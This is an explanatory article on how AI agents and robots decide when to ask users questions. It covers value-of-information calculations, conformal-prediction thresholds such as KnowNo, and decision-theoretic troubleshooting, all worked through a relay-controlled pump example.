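Losses in this example are in arbitrary units that cover time, parts and damage. The board is active-high with probability 0.7. Firmware for the right board adds no loss, firmware for the wrong board adds 40, firmware that handles both kinds adds 10, and a question adds 2. The pump is connected and has power, so an accurate report of whether it runs with the pin high identifies the board.

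- **Guess active-high:** the agent is wrong with probability 0.3, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 40 = 12. Guessing active-low would cost 0.7 × 40 = 28.
- **Build for both:** the cost is always 10.
- **Ask, and get a reliable answer:** the agent pays 2 for the question and then installs the right firmware, so the total is 2.

Without asking, the best option is to build for both, so *V*(*b*) is −10. A reliable answer would raise it to 0, so the value of information is 10, well above the query cost of 2.

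An answer can save the agent no more than it would spend building something that works in every state. If that takes 10 units, the answer is worth at most 10. If the current sensor and tested detection code were already in place and using them took only 1 unit, the question would not be worth asking.

Now suppose the user's answer is right with probability 0.8, whichever board they have. The agent first works out how likely each combination of board and answer is.

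| | User reports "running" | User reports "not running" |
|---|---|---|
| Board is active-high | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Board is active-low | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the user reports "running", the board is active-high with probability 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. Installing the active-high version then has an expected loss of 40 × 0.06 / 0.62, or about 3.9, which is less than the loss of 10 from building for both.

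If the user reports "not running", the probability that the board is active-low is only 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, because the report contradicts what the agent had good reason to expect. Installing the active-low version would have an expected cost of 40 × 0.14 / 0.38, or about 14.7, and the active-high version would cost more. The agent should build for both, because that costs only 10.

The expected cost of asking is therefore 2 + 0.62 × 3.87 + 0.38 × 10 = 8.2. Asking is still better than building for both straight away, but it saves only 1.8 units instead of 8. The agent also has to treat the answer as uncertain. If it always installed what the answer suggested, its expected cost would be 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10, and it would gain nothing by asking.

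The same steps work for any accuracy *r*. As long as the agent trusts "running" and builds for both after "not running", its expected loss is 2 for the question, plus 12(1 − *r*) for the times when "running" is wrong, plus 10(0.7 − 0.4*r*) for building for both. The total is 21 − 16*r*, which equals 10 when *r* is 11/16, or about 0.69. Below that, building for both without asking has a lower expected loss. If *r* is between 0.5 and about 0.56, the agent would build for both after either answer, so the value of information is zero. Above 0.875, it should install whichever version the answer supports.

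Sometimes the agent has no basis for a probability such as 0.7. Tang and colleagues measure the loss from not knowing a fact without a probability. They find the worse of each plan's two possible results and choose the plan whose worse result is least bad. In the pump example, either guess may lose 40 units while building for both loses 10, so the loss from not knowing is 10. This measure is also zero when one plan is best either way. But it ignores how likely each possibility is. If 99% of relay boards were active-high, guessing would have an expected loss of only 0.4 and asking a question, at a loss of 2, would be a waste, yet the measure would still be 10.

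### Letting a model estimate the value

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate every quantity in the formula except the utilities and the query cost, which they set themselves. At each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the probability of each hidden state and finds the best action under that belief.
2. It proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
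3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, then estimates its new belief and its new best action after each one.
4. It calculates the expected improvement and subtracts the query cost.
5. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it stops asking and acts.

They tested this with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals someone was thinking of, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, or buy a product after the researchers removed details from the request. They compared this agent with others that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or stopped once their confidence passed a set threshold.

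Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest scores came from a game that combined animals and diseases. A correct animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.01. GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the method and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold. These scores match the reported accuracies if each score is the total for ten animals and one diagnosis.

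Two example games show how the value-of-information method takes the stakes into account. In a medical diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in a wrong answer, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right. In an animal guessing game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence, while the threshold agent asked 17 to reach the same guess. These are single games, but the behaviour follows from the formula, which weights an error ten times as heavily in a diagnosis as in the animal game.

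The detailed results are less favourable to the value-of-information agent than the headline. In the combined game, an agent that always asked 20 questions about an animal and 10 about a disease scored 14.40, slightly more than the value-of-information agent's 14.14. But it needed 210 questions for ten animals and a diagnosis, compared with about 126, so it fell behind when the penalty rose to 0.05 points per question, scoring 6.00 against 9.07. With that penalty, the value-of-information agent also lost narrowly to simpler rules in the shopping task, with both models.

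The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In a separate series with Gemini, it led by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question but was 0.90 behind at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. If the estimates had been accurate, asking would have done at least as well on average as never asking, so the agent probably overestimated what it would learn. This matters for physical devices because going to look at one often takes the user more effort than answering a question about their preferences. The results also varied between runs. Gemini's score for the same game at the same penalty is 8.64 in one table and 7.38 in another, a gap almost as large as the method's biggest lead.

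### When the estimates are wrong

The formula is only as reliable as the probabilities the agent puts into it. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. An agent's probabilities for relay boards may be no more accurate than those for diseases, since the boards that appear most often in online tutorials aren't necessarily the ones users have.

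In the pump example, overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.97 that the board is active-high, when 0.7 would be right. Asking would lose 2 units, and the agent expects to lose only 1.2 by guessing, so it guesses. The true expected loss from guessing is 12 units, 10 more than from asking. If the agent instead believes 0.7 when 0.97 would be right, it asks and loses 2 units, only 0.8 more than the true expected loss from guessing.

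Dong and colleagues' method also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the pump is equally likely to be on either pair of the relay's contacts, so the contacts might reverse the effect of the polarity. Learning only the polarity or only the contacts wouldn't tell the agent whether a high pin will run the pump. Each question therefore has a value of zero on its own, so the agent asks neither and builds for both cases at a cost of 10. Asking both questions would have cost 4. Asking whether the pump is running with the pin high would have been enough, at a cost of 2, because the answer reflects the combined effect of the polarity and the contacts.

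This also happens in less artificial problems. In Tang and colleagues' door-to-door ride task, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference to an agent that knew only the records. Once the agent knew all the other missing facts, not knowing about the limit could reduce the plan's value by 14%. The loss from not knowing about one vehicle's early return instead fell from 35% to less than 1%.

Looking further ahead is possible in principle but rarely practical, as Boutilier and colleagues explain. The computation needed to find the best plan in a POMDP can grow exponentially with the number of states and steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use one-step estimates for the same reason and call them short-sighted.

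Dong and colleagues set the query cost by hand and use the same value for every question, which does not account for how much the cost varies between questions. They describe accurate modelling of mental effort as an open problem. Still, a rough estimate is often enough. In the pump example, a question with a reliable answer is worth asking at any cost below 10, so it makes no difference whether the true cost is 2 or 5. If answers are right only 80% of the time, the limit falls to 3.8, and the agent has much less room for error in its estimate.

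### Guessing while the user watches

A guess can also give the agent information if the user is there to correct it. The agent could test the active-high version for two seconds with the hose in a bucket and rely on the user to say if nothing happens. If a wrong guess then loses 3 units instead of 40, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units, less than the 2 units lost by asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included such corrections in their calculation. When users could correct its answers, their agent with Llama 3.1 8B needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and its answers were about as good as before. The other methods they tested needed more, because they could not calculate that a correction might take less effort than a question.

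Corrections work only if the user notices the mistake before it does damage. This is easier with a written answer, which the user sees at once, than with a device. A pump's first scheduled run may happen when nobody is nearby, so the user's silence doesn't mean the guess was right.

The correction also has to contain enough information. Tang and colleagues had 19 people answer a planning agent's questions and judge its plans. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. Such a reply is enough to settle the relay's polarity, because if active-high is wrong, the relay must be active-low. It is much less useful when the pump might be silent because of its power supply, its fuse or a blocked inlet.

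Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method only with simulated users, and it doesn't yet handle dual control, in which the agent and the user each have controls and readings that the other lacks. Many repairs involve dual control. For example, the agent sets the pin while the user holds the plug, so a correction may describe a device that the user has just changed.

### The case for asking less

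Every question interrupts the user, who may have to stop other work, walk to the device and remember what the agent was trying to do. If the user is asleep or away, the agent may have to wait for hours to save a few minutes of programming. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent that asks too often risks losing the user's trust. Frequent minor questions may also lead the user to answer carelessly. If that made the user's answers right only 65% of the time instead of 80%, the polarity question would no longer be worth asking.

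These are good reasons to drop questions with little value, but the agent can reduce many of these burdens, for example by asking several questions at once. If going to the pump takes the user 1.5 units of effort and each look takes 0.5, four separate questions take 8 units, while four in one message take 3.5. The agent may ask something that an earlier answer would have made unnecessary, but an extra look takes only 0.5 units once the user is at the pump.

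Delay matters only if the agent has nothing else to do. Suppose the agent loses 2 units by asking and 1 unit for each hour it waits idle. It loses less by asking and waiting than by building for both cases, as long as the reliable answer comes within eight hours. If it spends three of the waiting hours on the schedule and the clock, work it had to do anyway, the limit rises to eleven hours. The agent should therefore ask early, continue with reversible work, and decide in advance what to do if no answer arrives.

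More reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent better at deciding when to ask the user. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the "low" setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information. But in Zhao and colleagues' record tasks, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to look up the missing record. More reasoning may help an agent use its own tools without making it more likely to ask a person.

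The best choice depends heavily on the stakes. The table shows the expected cost of each option in the pump example if a wrong guess costs 5 units (perhaps a quick reinstallation), 40 units, or 400 units (perhaps a flooded room).

| Cost of a wrong guess | Guess active-high | Build for both | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
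| 40 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 400 | 120 | 10 | 2 | 12 |

If mistakes do little damage and are easy to undo, the agent should guess. If a mistake means a loss of 40, it should ask, even if a fifth of answers are wrong. If the loss is 400, asking is still best when the answer is reliable, but an answer that is right 80% of the time is useless because the remaining risk would lead the agent to build for both boards whatever the user said. At that loss, asking is justified only if the answer is right at least about 96% of the time. If the agent can't expect that and the damage would be irreversible, it should build the design that works on either board.

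## Setting a confidence threshold for asking

An agent often can't put a number on the damage a wrong guess would do or on the user's time. It can then use a simpler rule and act on the most likely option if that option's probability is above a threshold, and otherwise ask. In the pump example, the agent believes with probability 0.7 that the relay board is active-high, so with a threshold of 0.9 it would ask. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

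### Why raw confidence is a poor trigger

A model is *calibrated* if it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If an overconfident agent is 97% confident when it should be 70% confident, it passes a 90% threshold and doesn't ask the user.

Language models assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) they produce. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence, but longer sentences tend to score lower whatever they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by turning a robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four possible steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for "an option not listed here". The probability the model assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These probabilities could still mislead, because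 GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the confidence of these models also did not match how often they succeeded. To correct this, they propose combining the confidence from several prompts and fitting a separate adjustment for each part of the action. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the model's internal features instead of token probabilities, which also works for models that output continuous movements.

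### How conformal prediction chooses the threshold

Conformal prediction leaves the model's confidence as it is and adjusts the threshold to fit. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot decide when to ask a person for help. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect *N* calibration cases like those the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model gave the right option little weight.
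3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new case, keep every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. These options form the *prediction set*.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is set by the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If three options have confidences of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the robot keeps the first two and asks the person to choose. If the confidences are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps only the first and acts on it.

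The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the prediction set contains the right option. The robot then either acts on that option or lets the person pick it.

This argument doesn't require the model to be calibrated. If the model is often confident in the wrong option, the right options in the calibration cases get low confidence. This lowers the cut-off and lets more options pass, so the user gets more questions rather than more mistakes. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L, the Google model in their main experiments, with GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases in which the system asked for help rose from 67% to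 86%.

When tasks have several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in the right option across those steps. The resulting cut-off applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole plan.

### KnowNo's robot experiments

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler, uncalibrated rule. The simpler rule adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted that level until KnowNo and the simpler rule produced correct plans equally often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food on a table. In the other, a mobile robot moved objects around an office kitchen.

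| Experiment and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | None |

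KnowNo came close to its target for correct plans in both experiments and asked less often than the simpler rule, but the sorting robot still asked at least once in 92% of its trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The simpler rule's uncalibrated confidence level was hard to interpret. In the sorting task, the rule needed a level of 58% to get 76% of plans right, and at 75% it would have asked at 87% of steps.

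Nearly all the questions concerned the user's wishes, such as which foods they liked or which drawer they meant. The exception was a test with two robot arms, each able to reach only part of the table. The user asked for a mango without saying which side of the table they were standing on, which is a physical fact. The robot got 84% of plans right against a target of 85%, and asked in 92% of cases. This shows the method can handle a physical question. But every instruction in the test was ambiguous, so the test gives little evidence of whether the robot can tell when no question is needed.

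### What later robots ask for

KnowNo's closest successors also ask users what they want, and most try to improve the model's confidence before applying the threshold. *LBAP* (2024) accounts for whether the robot can carry out each action. *Introspective Planning* gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguous tasks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller prediction sets, so the robot needs a person to choose its next action less often, and then applies conformal prediction as usual to preserve the guarantee.

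A robot may also understand the request but be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates this problem from that of an unclear request. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model choose among the results and "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to steer the arm.

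The raw scores were overconfident here too. If every movement put a block in the right-hand hole, the model favoured that result even when the user had asked for the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and might be left-handed. Having the model first list what the user could mean reduced the problem. On a real robot arm, clarifying questions, which were again about what the user wanted, raised success with ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version.

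In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the planner checks a structured record of the objects in the scene before it asks the user or another robot to clarify an instruction. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) lets the robot move its camera. When a label was hidden or too small to read, this robot looked again, while two versions with a fixed camera asked the user. A better view would have made those questions about the physical scene unnecessary. The robot that could move its camera asked only about preferences, such as which medicine the user wanted. A vision-language model decided when to ask, without a calibrated threshold.

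Robots run by vision-language-action models usually ask for an action, not for a preference or a fact. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small classifier to judge at each step whether a robot in a toy kitchen needed help, based on how uncertainty varied across the tokens of each motor command. When trained on labels for individual steps, the classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with only 46% to 50% for conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score. The thresholds were meant to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. Those calibrated on the same labels missed about 18%, but they triggered so many requests that only about a third were necessary.

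A threshold for single steps also doesn't show how often the whole task will fail. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates on complete tasks. The robot runs the calibration tasks with each candidate threshold, and its failures are counted. A threshold passes if the robot fails so rarely that the result would be unlikely if its true failure rate were the highest the user accepts. For example, with 100 tasks, a 20% limit on the failure rate and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a threshold, a single candidate passes with at most 13 failures. With ten candidates, each passes with at most 9, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The robot then uses the passing threshold that led to the fewest requests.

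In simulation, this method reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. With the best-performing model, average success rose from 63% to 72%, compared with about 66% when the robot asked equally often at random moments. But the robot asked at 49% of its decisions. In these tests, a separately trained program supplied the answers. A person who had to provide half of a robot's actions might prefer to do the task themselves.

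### What the guarantee leaves out

The counting argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. An agent calibrated on hobbyists' relay boards may be wrong much more often in a factory, and the procedure would not reveal it. When Karli and colleagues rearranged the kitchen and added new objects, the conformal thresholds raised many false alarms and their accuracy was near chance.

The natural remedy is to recalibrate where the robot will work. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, and four hours for longer tasks. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues recalibrate on fresh tasks whenever their robot adds corrections to its memory, because the additions change how it acts. Recalibrating is practical for a robot that does similar jobs all day. The user with one pump has no set of cases to calibrate on, so a developer would have to collect them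 from many users and recalibrate for each new model.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose nine users in ten have a common board that the agent always identifies correctly, and the tenth has an unusual one that it always gets wrong without asking. The agent meets a 90% guarantee exactly, but owners of unusual boards get no protection. Calibrating separately for each group can help, as Ren and colleagues did for three kinds of vague instruction, but the agent has to know which group a new case belongs to, and it doesn't if two boards produce the same readings.

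The target coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. With 99 cases and a 10% target error rate, the true coverage falls within about 3 percentage points of 90% for roughly two calibration sets in three. Ren and colleagues addressed this with 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, chosen so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

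The threshold can't recover a correct option that is missing from the list. KnowNo includes option E for this case, so that the person can supply the missing action, and the guarantee covers it if E is the right answer in some of the calibration cases. But the model may not detect that anything is missing. Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the text given to the model has to describe the relevant objects. In two of Liu and Yang's scenes, the requested object was outside the camera's first view, and the fixed-camera robots could only choose among objects they had already seen. An agent that considers only the relay's polarity could similarly overlook an unplugged pump.

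Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly. Suppose a robot with a 10% error rate asks in 60% of cases and a fifth of the answers are wrong. Its failure rate could reach 10% + 12% = 22%. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work, which might include modelling how reliable a particular helper is. Another solution would be to calibrate on whole tasks with real helpers, so that the failures include those caused by wrong answers.

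Finally, a single error rate doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. In the pump example, where getting a reliable answer counts as a loss of 2 units, guessing is better than asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 2 divided by the resulting loss. That is 40% for a loss of 5, 5% for a loss of 40 and 0.5% for a loss of 400. KnowNo lets the user set a lower error rate for dangerous jobs, but a lower rate requires more calibration data. At 0.5%, conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration cases before it can exclude any option. The threshold is still useful when an operator can't assign a loss to a flood or a minute of the user's time, because they may well still be able to accept one failure in twenty.

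### Asking when a situation is new or risky

In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a person, who takes over when it gets into trouble and shows it how to recover. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the robot request these interventions itself when a situation was new or risky. They measured novelty by training several versions of the control program on different samples of the demonstrations and checking how much the versions' actions differed. They measured risk by training the robot to estimate its chance of completing the task from its current state. A familiar situation can still be risky, for example when the robot has to thread a ring over a peg.

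In ThriftyDAgger, the user sets a budget, such as requests at 1% of time steps, and the robot sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations it has already met exceed it. This keeps the number of requests roughly fixed, which suits a person with little time to spare. But the error rate can vary, so they can't tell from the budget how many failures to expect. KnowNo instead fixes the error rate and lets the number of questions vary.

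In a simulated ring-and-peg task, a robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had decided when to intervene during training. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure reduced its solo successes to 49 of 100. Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with the best alternatives, and interrupted the players less.

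*Physical AI* points out that the method depends on how well it estimates novelty and risk. Yuan and colleagues note that versions of a control program may disagree about how to grasp a cup even though every version would succeed. On their two tasks with a real robot arm, a robot that asked whenever such versions disagreed needed a person for 16% and 26% of steps, compared with 6% and 5% for their own method. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) instead trains the robot to predict when a person would step in, so requests become rarer as the robot improves and nobody has to set a budget.

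*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses task progress, instead of novelty and risk, to decide when the robot should ask for help. A general-purpose model estimates from the robot's camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot asks a person to take over if the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. On each of four simulated tasks, this method could distinguish failed from successful attempts with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) of at least 96%. ThriftyDAgger and the other methods tested did worse at their best settings. The same settings also worked across four tasks on a real robot, with no recalibration as the robot learned.

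A progress trigger reacts only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable for a dropped block but too late for a flooded room. It also works only if the agent can observe what matters, which it can't do from the log of the dark light.

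## Choosing which observation to ask for next

Once an agent has decided to ask, it still has to choose a question. If the pump in the example stays silent, the user could listen for a click from the relay, check the plug, feel whether the motor is warm, or look for a blocked inlet. Some of these checks take more effort than others, and some rule out more causes. Researchers in fault diagnosis have studied this choice since the 1980s. Some of them built systems in which a program chooses the checks and an untrained user carries them out.

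### Finding the faulty part in few measurements

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that finds faults in electronic circuits. The program needs a plan of the circuit, a description of how each part behaves when it works, and the probability that each part fails. It doesn't need a list of the ways parts can fail, because it treats any part that doesn't match its description as faulty.

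The main example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. The first adder adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second adds the outputs of multipliers 2 and 3. With the given inputs, each multiplier should produce 6 and each adder 12. The second adder produces 12, but the first produces 10.

A *candidate* is a set of faulty parts that would explain every measurement so far. Either the first adder or multiplier 1 could be the only faulty part. Multiplier 2 also feeds the first adder, but if it alone were faulty, the second adder's output would be wrong too. A fault in multiplier 2 therefore fits the measurements only if a second fault, in multiplier 3 or the second adder, cancels the error. If each part fails independently with a probability of 1%, two such faults are unlikely, so the program gives the first adder and multiplier 1 a probability of about 48% each. After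 every measurement, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. A candidate's probability drops to zero if it implies a different value from the one measured, and rises if it implies the measured value.

To choose the next measurement, the program uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the candidates:

*H* = −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*,

where *p_i* is the probability of candidate *i*. Entropy is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. A measurement *x* may give several results *v*, so the program calculates the entropy it would be left with after each result and averages them:

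*H_e*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* = *v*) *H*(after *x* = *v*).

"Diagnosing Multiple Faults" (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) recommends the measurement that is expected to leave the lowest entropy over the candidate diagnoses. The paper justifies this by analogy with a search that halves the possibilities at each step, which takes about log(1/*p*) steps to reach a candidate of probability *p*. Entropy is the average of log(1/*p*) over the candidates, so it estimates how many more measurements will be needed on average.

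In the example, the best measurement is the output of multiplier 1. If it is 6, the first adder is faulty with 94% probability, and if it is 4, multiplier 1 must be faulty. Measuring the output of multiplier 3 would provide almost no information, because it should be 6 under both leading candidates.

The pump is more like another of their examples, a chain of four inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Before there is any sign of trouble, the best place to measure is the end of the chain, where a fault in any of the four could show up. If the output there is wrong, the best place to measure next is the middle, or just after the first inverter if that one is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others. With the pump, an agent could similarly start by asking whether water is flowing. If it isn't, the agent can switch the pin and ask whether the relay clicks. A click suggests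 that the program, the pin and the relay's coil work, so the trouble is probably further along, in the contacts, the pump's power supply, the motor or the hose. If the plug often comes loose, the agent should ask about it first.

Some of the program's assumptions don't suit an agent with a remote user. It assumes that the design is correct, so it attributes any difference between the plan and the device to a faulty part. An agent that wrote the firmware also has to consider errors in its own code. The program also assumes that no part works only some of the time, as a plug with a loose contact might. It treats every measurement as taking the same effort, which is rarely true of a user's checks.

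### When the aim is a working device

In an article also titled *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995) point out that people usually diagnose a device only to get it repaired. In *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, they therefore judge a plan by its *expected cost of repair*, the average total cost of its questions and repairs until the device works.

They begin with plans that contain only repairs. Suppose exactly one part is faulty, the cost of a repair doesn't depend on when it happens, and the user can see for free whether the device works after each one. Let *p_i* be the probability that repair *i* fixes the device and *C_i* its cost. The best plan then starts with the repair that has the highest ratio *p_i* / *C_i* and continues in descending order. Its expected cost of repair is

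ECR = Σ (1 − *p*₁ − … − *p*₍*i*−1₎) *C_i*.

The part in brackets is the probability that every earlier repair has failed, since the user pays for repair *i* only in that case.

For example, suppose the pump is silent because of either a loose plug (probability 0.2) or a broken motor (probability 0.8). Pushing the plug in costs 1 and replacing the motor costs 10. The ratio of probability to cost is 0.2 for the plug and 0.08 for the motor, so the user should try the plug first, even though the motor is four times as likely to be the cause. The expected cost is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 if the user starts with the plug and 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.2 if the user starts with the motor.

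The plan can also include calling a professional who is certain to fix the device. If the call costs *C_s*, the user should call once 1 / *C_s* exceeds the ratio for every remaining repair.

Now suppose the agent can ask a question *o* that costs *C_o* and has possible answers *k*. The expected cost of asking it and then choosing the best order of repairs for each answer is

ECO(*o*) = *C_o* + Σ *P*(*o* = *k*) ECR(given *o* = *k*).

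The agent should ask only if the expected cost of repair (ECR) is lower with the question than without it. This is the value-of-information rule with repair costs in place of utilities.

For example, a device might have one of three faults, A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each repair costs 10. If the agent asks nothing, the user repairs A, then B if that fails, then C if both fail, for an expected cost of 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 17. The table shows what happens if the agent first asks a question that costs 1 and always gets a correct answer.

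| Question | Expected repairs after "yes" | Expected repairs after "no" | Total with the question | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 10 | 14 | 13 | 1.00 bit |
| Is it B? | 10 | 12.86 | 13 | 0.88 bits |
| Is it C? | 10 | 13.75 | 14 | 0.72 bits |

If the user says it isn't A, B has a probability of 0.6 and C of 0.4. Repairing B and then, if necessary, C costs 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14 on average. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 13.

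Asking about A and asking about B reduce the expected cost equally, although an agent that minimises entropy would ask about A, because that answer is the most informative. An answer saves money only by sparing the user failed repairs. Asking about A spares them one failed repair whenever the fault is B or C, which is half the time. Asking about B does the same, because the user goes straight to B if the fault is B and skips it if the fault is C. Asking about C spares them two failed repairs, but only in the 20% of cases where the fault is C.

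The agent should also count the effort the user needs to answer each question. If the user had to open the housing to check for A, and that effort counted as 5, the total would be 17 and asking about A would have no benefit. The agent should then ask about B, or about C if the user can't check B.

Information and savings can differ much more than this. Suppose the pump's controller has frozen and a restart would fix it, whether the cause was a dip in the supply voltage or a spark of static electricity. If the two causes are equally likely, an agent that tries to reduce entropy would ask which one it was, because the answer provides one bit of information. But the answer saves nothing, because the user restarts the controller either way.

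Choosing the question that gives the most information can also mislead the agent when there are other faults to consider. Suppose the cause is a voltage dip with probability 0.4, static with probability 0.4, or a broken relay with probability 0.2. A restart costs 1 and fixes the first two, while a new relay costs 10. Asking whether there was a voltage dip gives 0.97 bits but is worth nothing, because the user should try a restart first whatever the answer. Asking whether the relay is broken gives only 0.72 bits but is worth 0.2, because it saves the user a pointless restart in a fifth of cases. If each question costs 1, the agent should ask neither and suggest a restart.

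The cause matters more if the fault is likely to return. A user whose supply voltage dips every evening needs a better power supply, and an agent that stops as soon as the pump runs would miss that. The agent can treat "restart" and "restart and replace the power supply" as different repairs with different long-term consequences.

### What questions saved in tests on cars and printers

Heckerman and colleagues tested their decision-theoretic planner on 1,000 simulated cars that would not start. It spent an average of $154 per car. A planner that repaired parts in a fixed order, starting with those cheapest to inspect, spent $298, and one that chose repairs at random spent $457. A planner given the faults in advance would have spent $127, about $27 less than the decision-theoretic planner and about $171 less than the fixed-order one.

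These results are a best case for the planner, because its model of the car was the same one that generated the faults. The other two planners made only repairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from asking questions and how much came from ordering the repairs better.

Langseth and Jensen (2003), in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems*, describe a system from SACSO, a joint project of Aalborg University and Hewlett-Packard to help users fix their own printers. They examined the effect of questions separately by comparing the expected cost of plans with questions, plans with only repairs, and the best possible plan. The comparison used nine of the system's models of printer problems, each with 6 to 16 repairs and 2 to 10 questions. They conclude that the questions were clearly important, and that their quick, approximate method for planning when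 to ask them may be quite reasonable.

The system has a model for each of about 40 problems, such as pages that come out too light. A typical model contains 30 repairs and 15 questions. The user chooses the problem on a web page. The system then suggests one step at a time and asks for the result, until the printer works or nothing is left to try.

It asks two kinds of question. A symptom question is about what the device does, such as "Does the printer test-page print correctly?" If the page does, the trouble probably lies in the program that sent the document. A configuration question is about the device's surroundings, such as which operating system the computer runs. A Linux user, for example, can't have a problem with the Windows printer driver. An agent that runs on the user's computer could answer many configuration questions itself.

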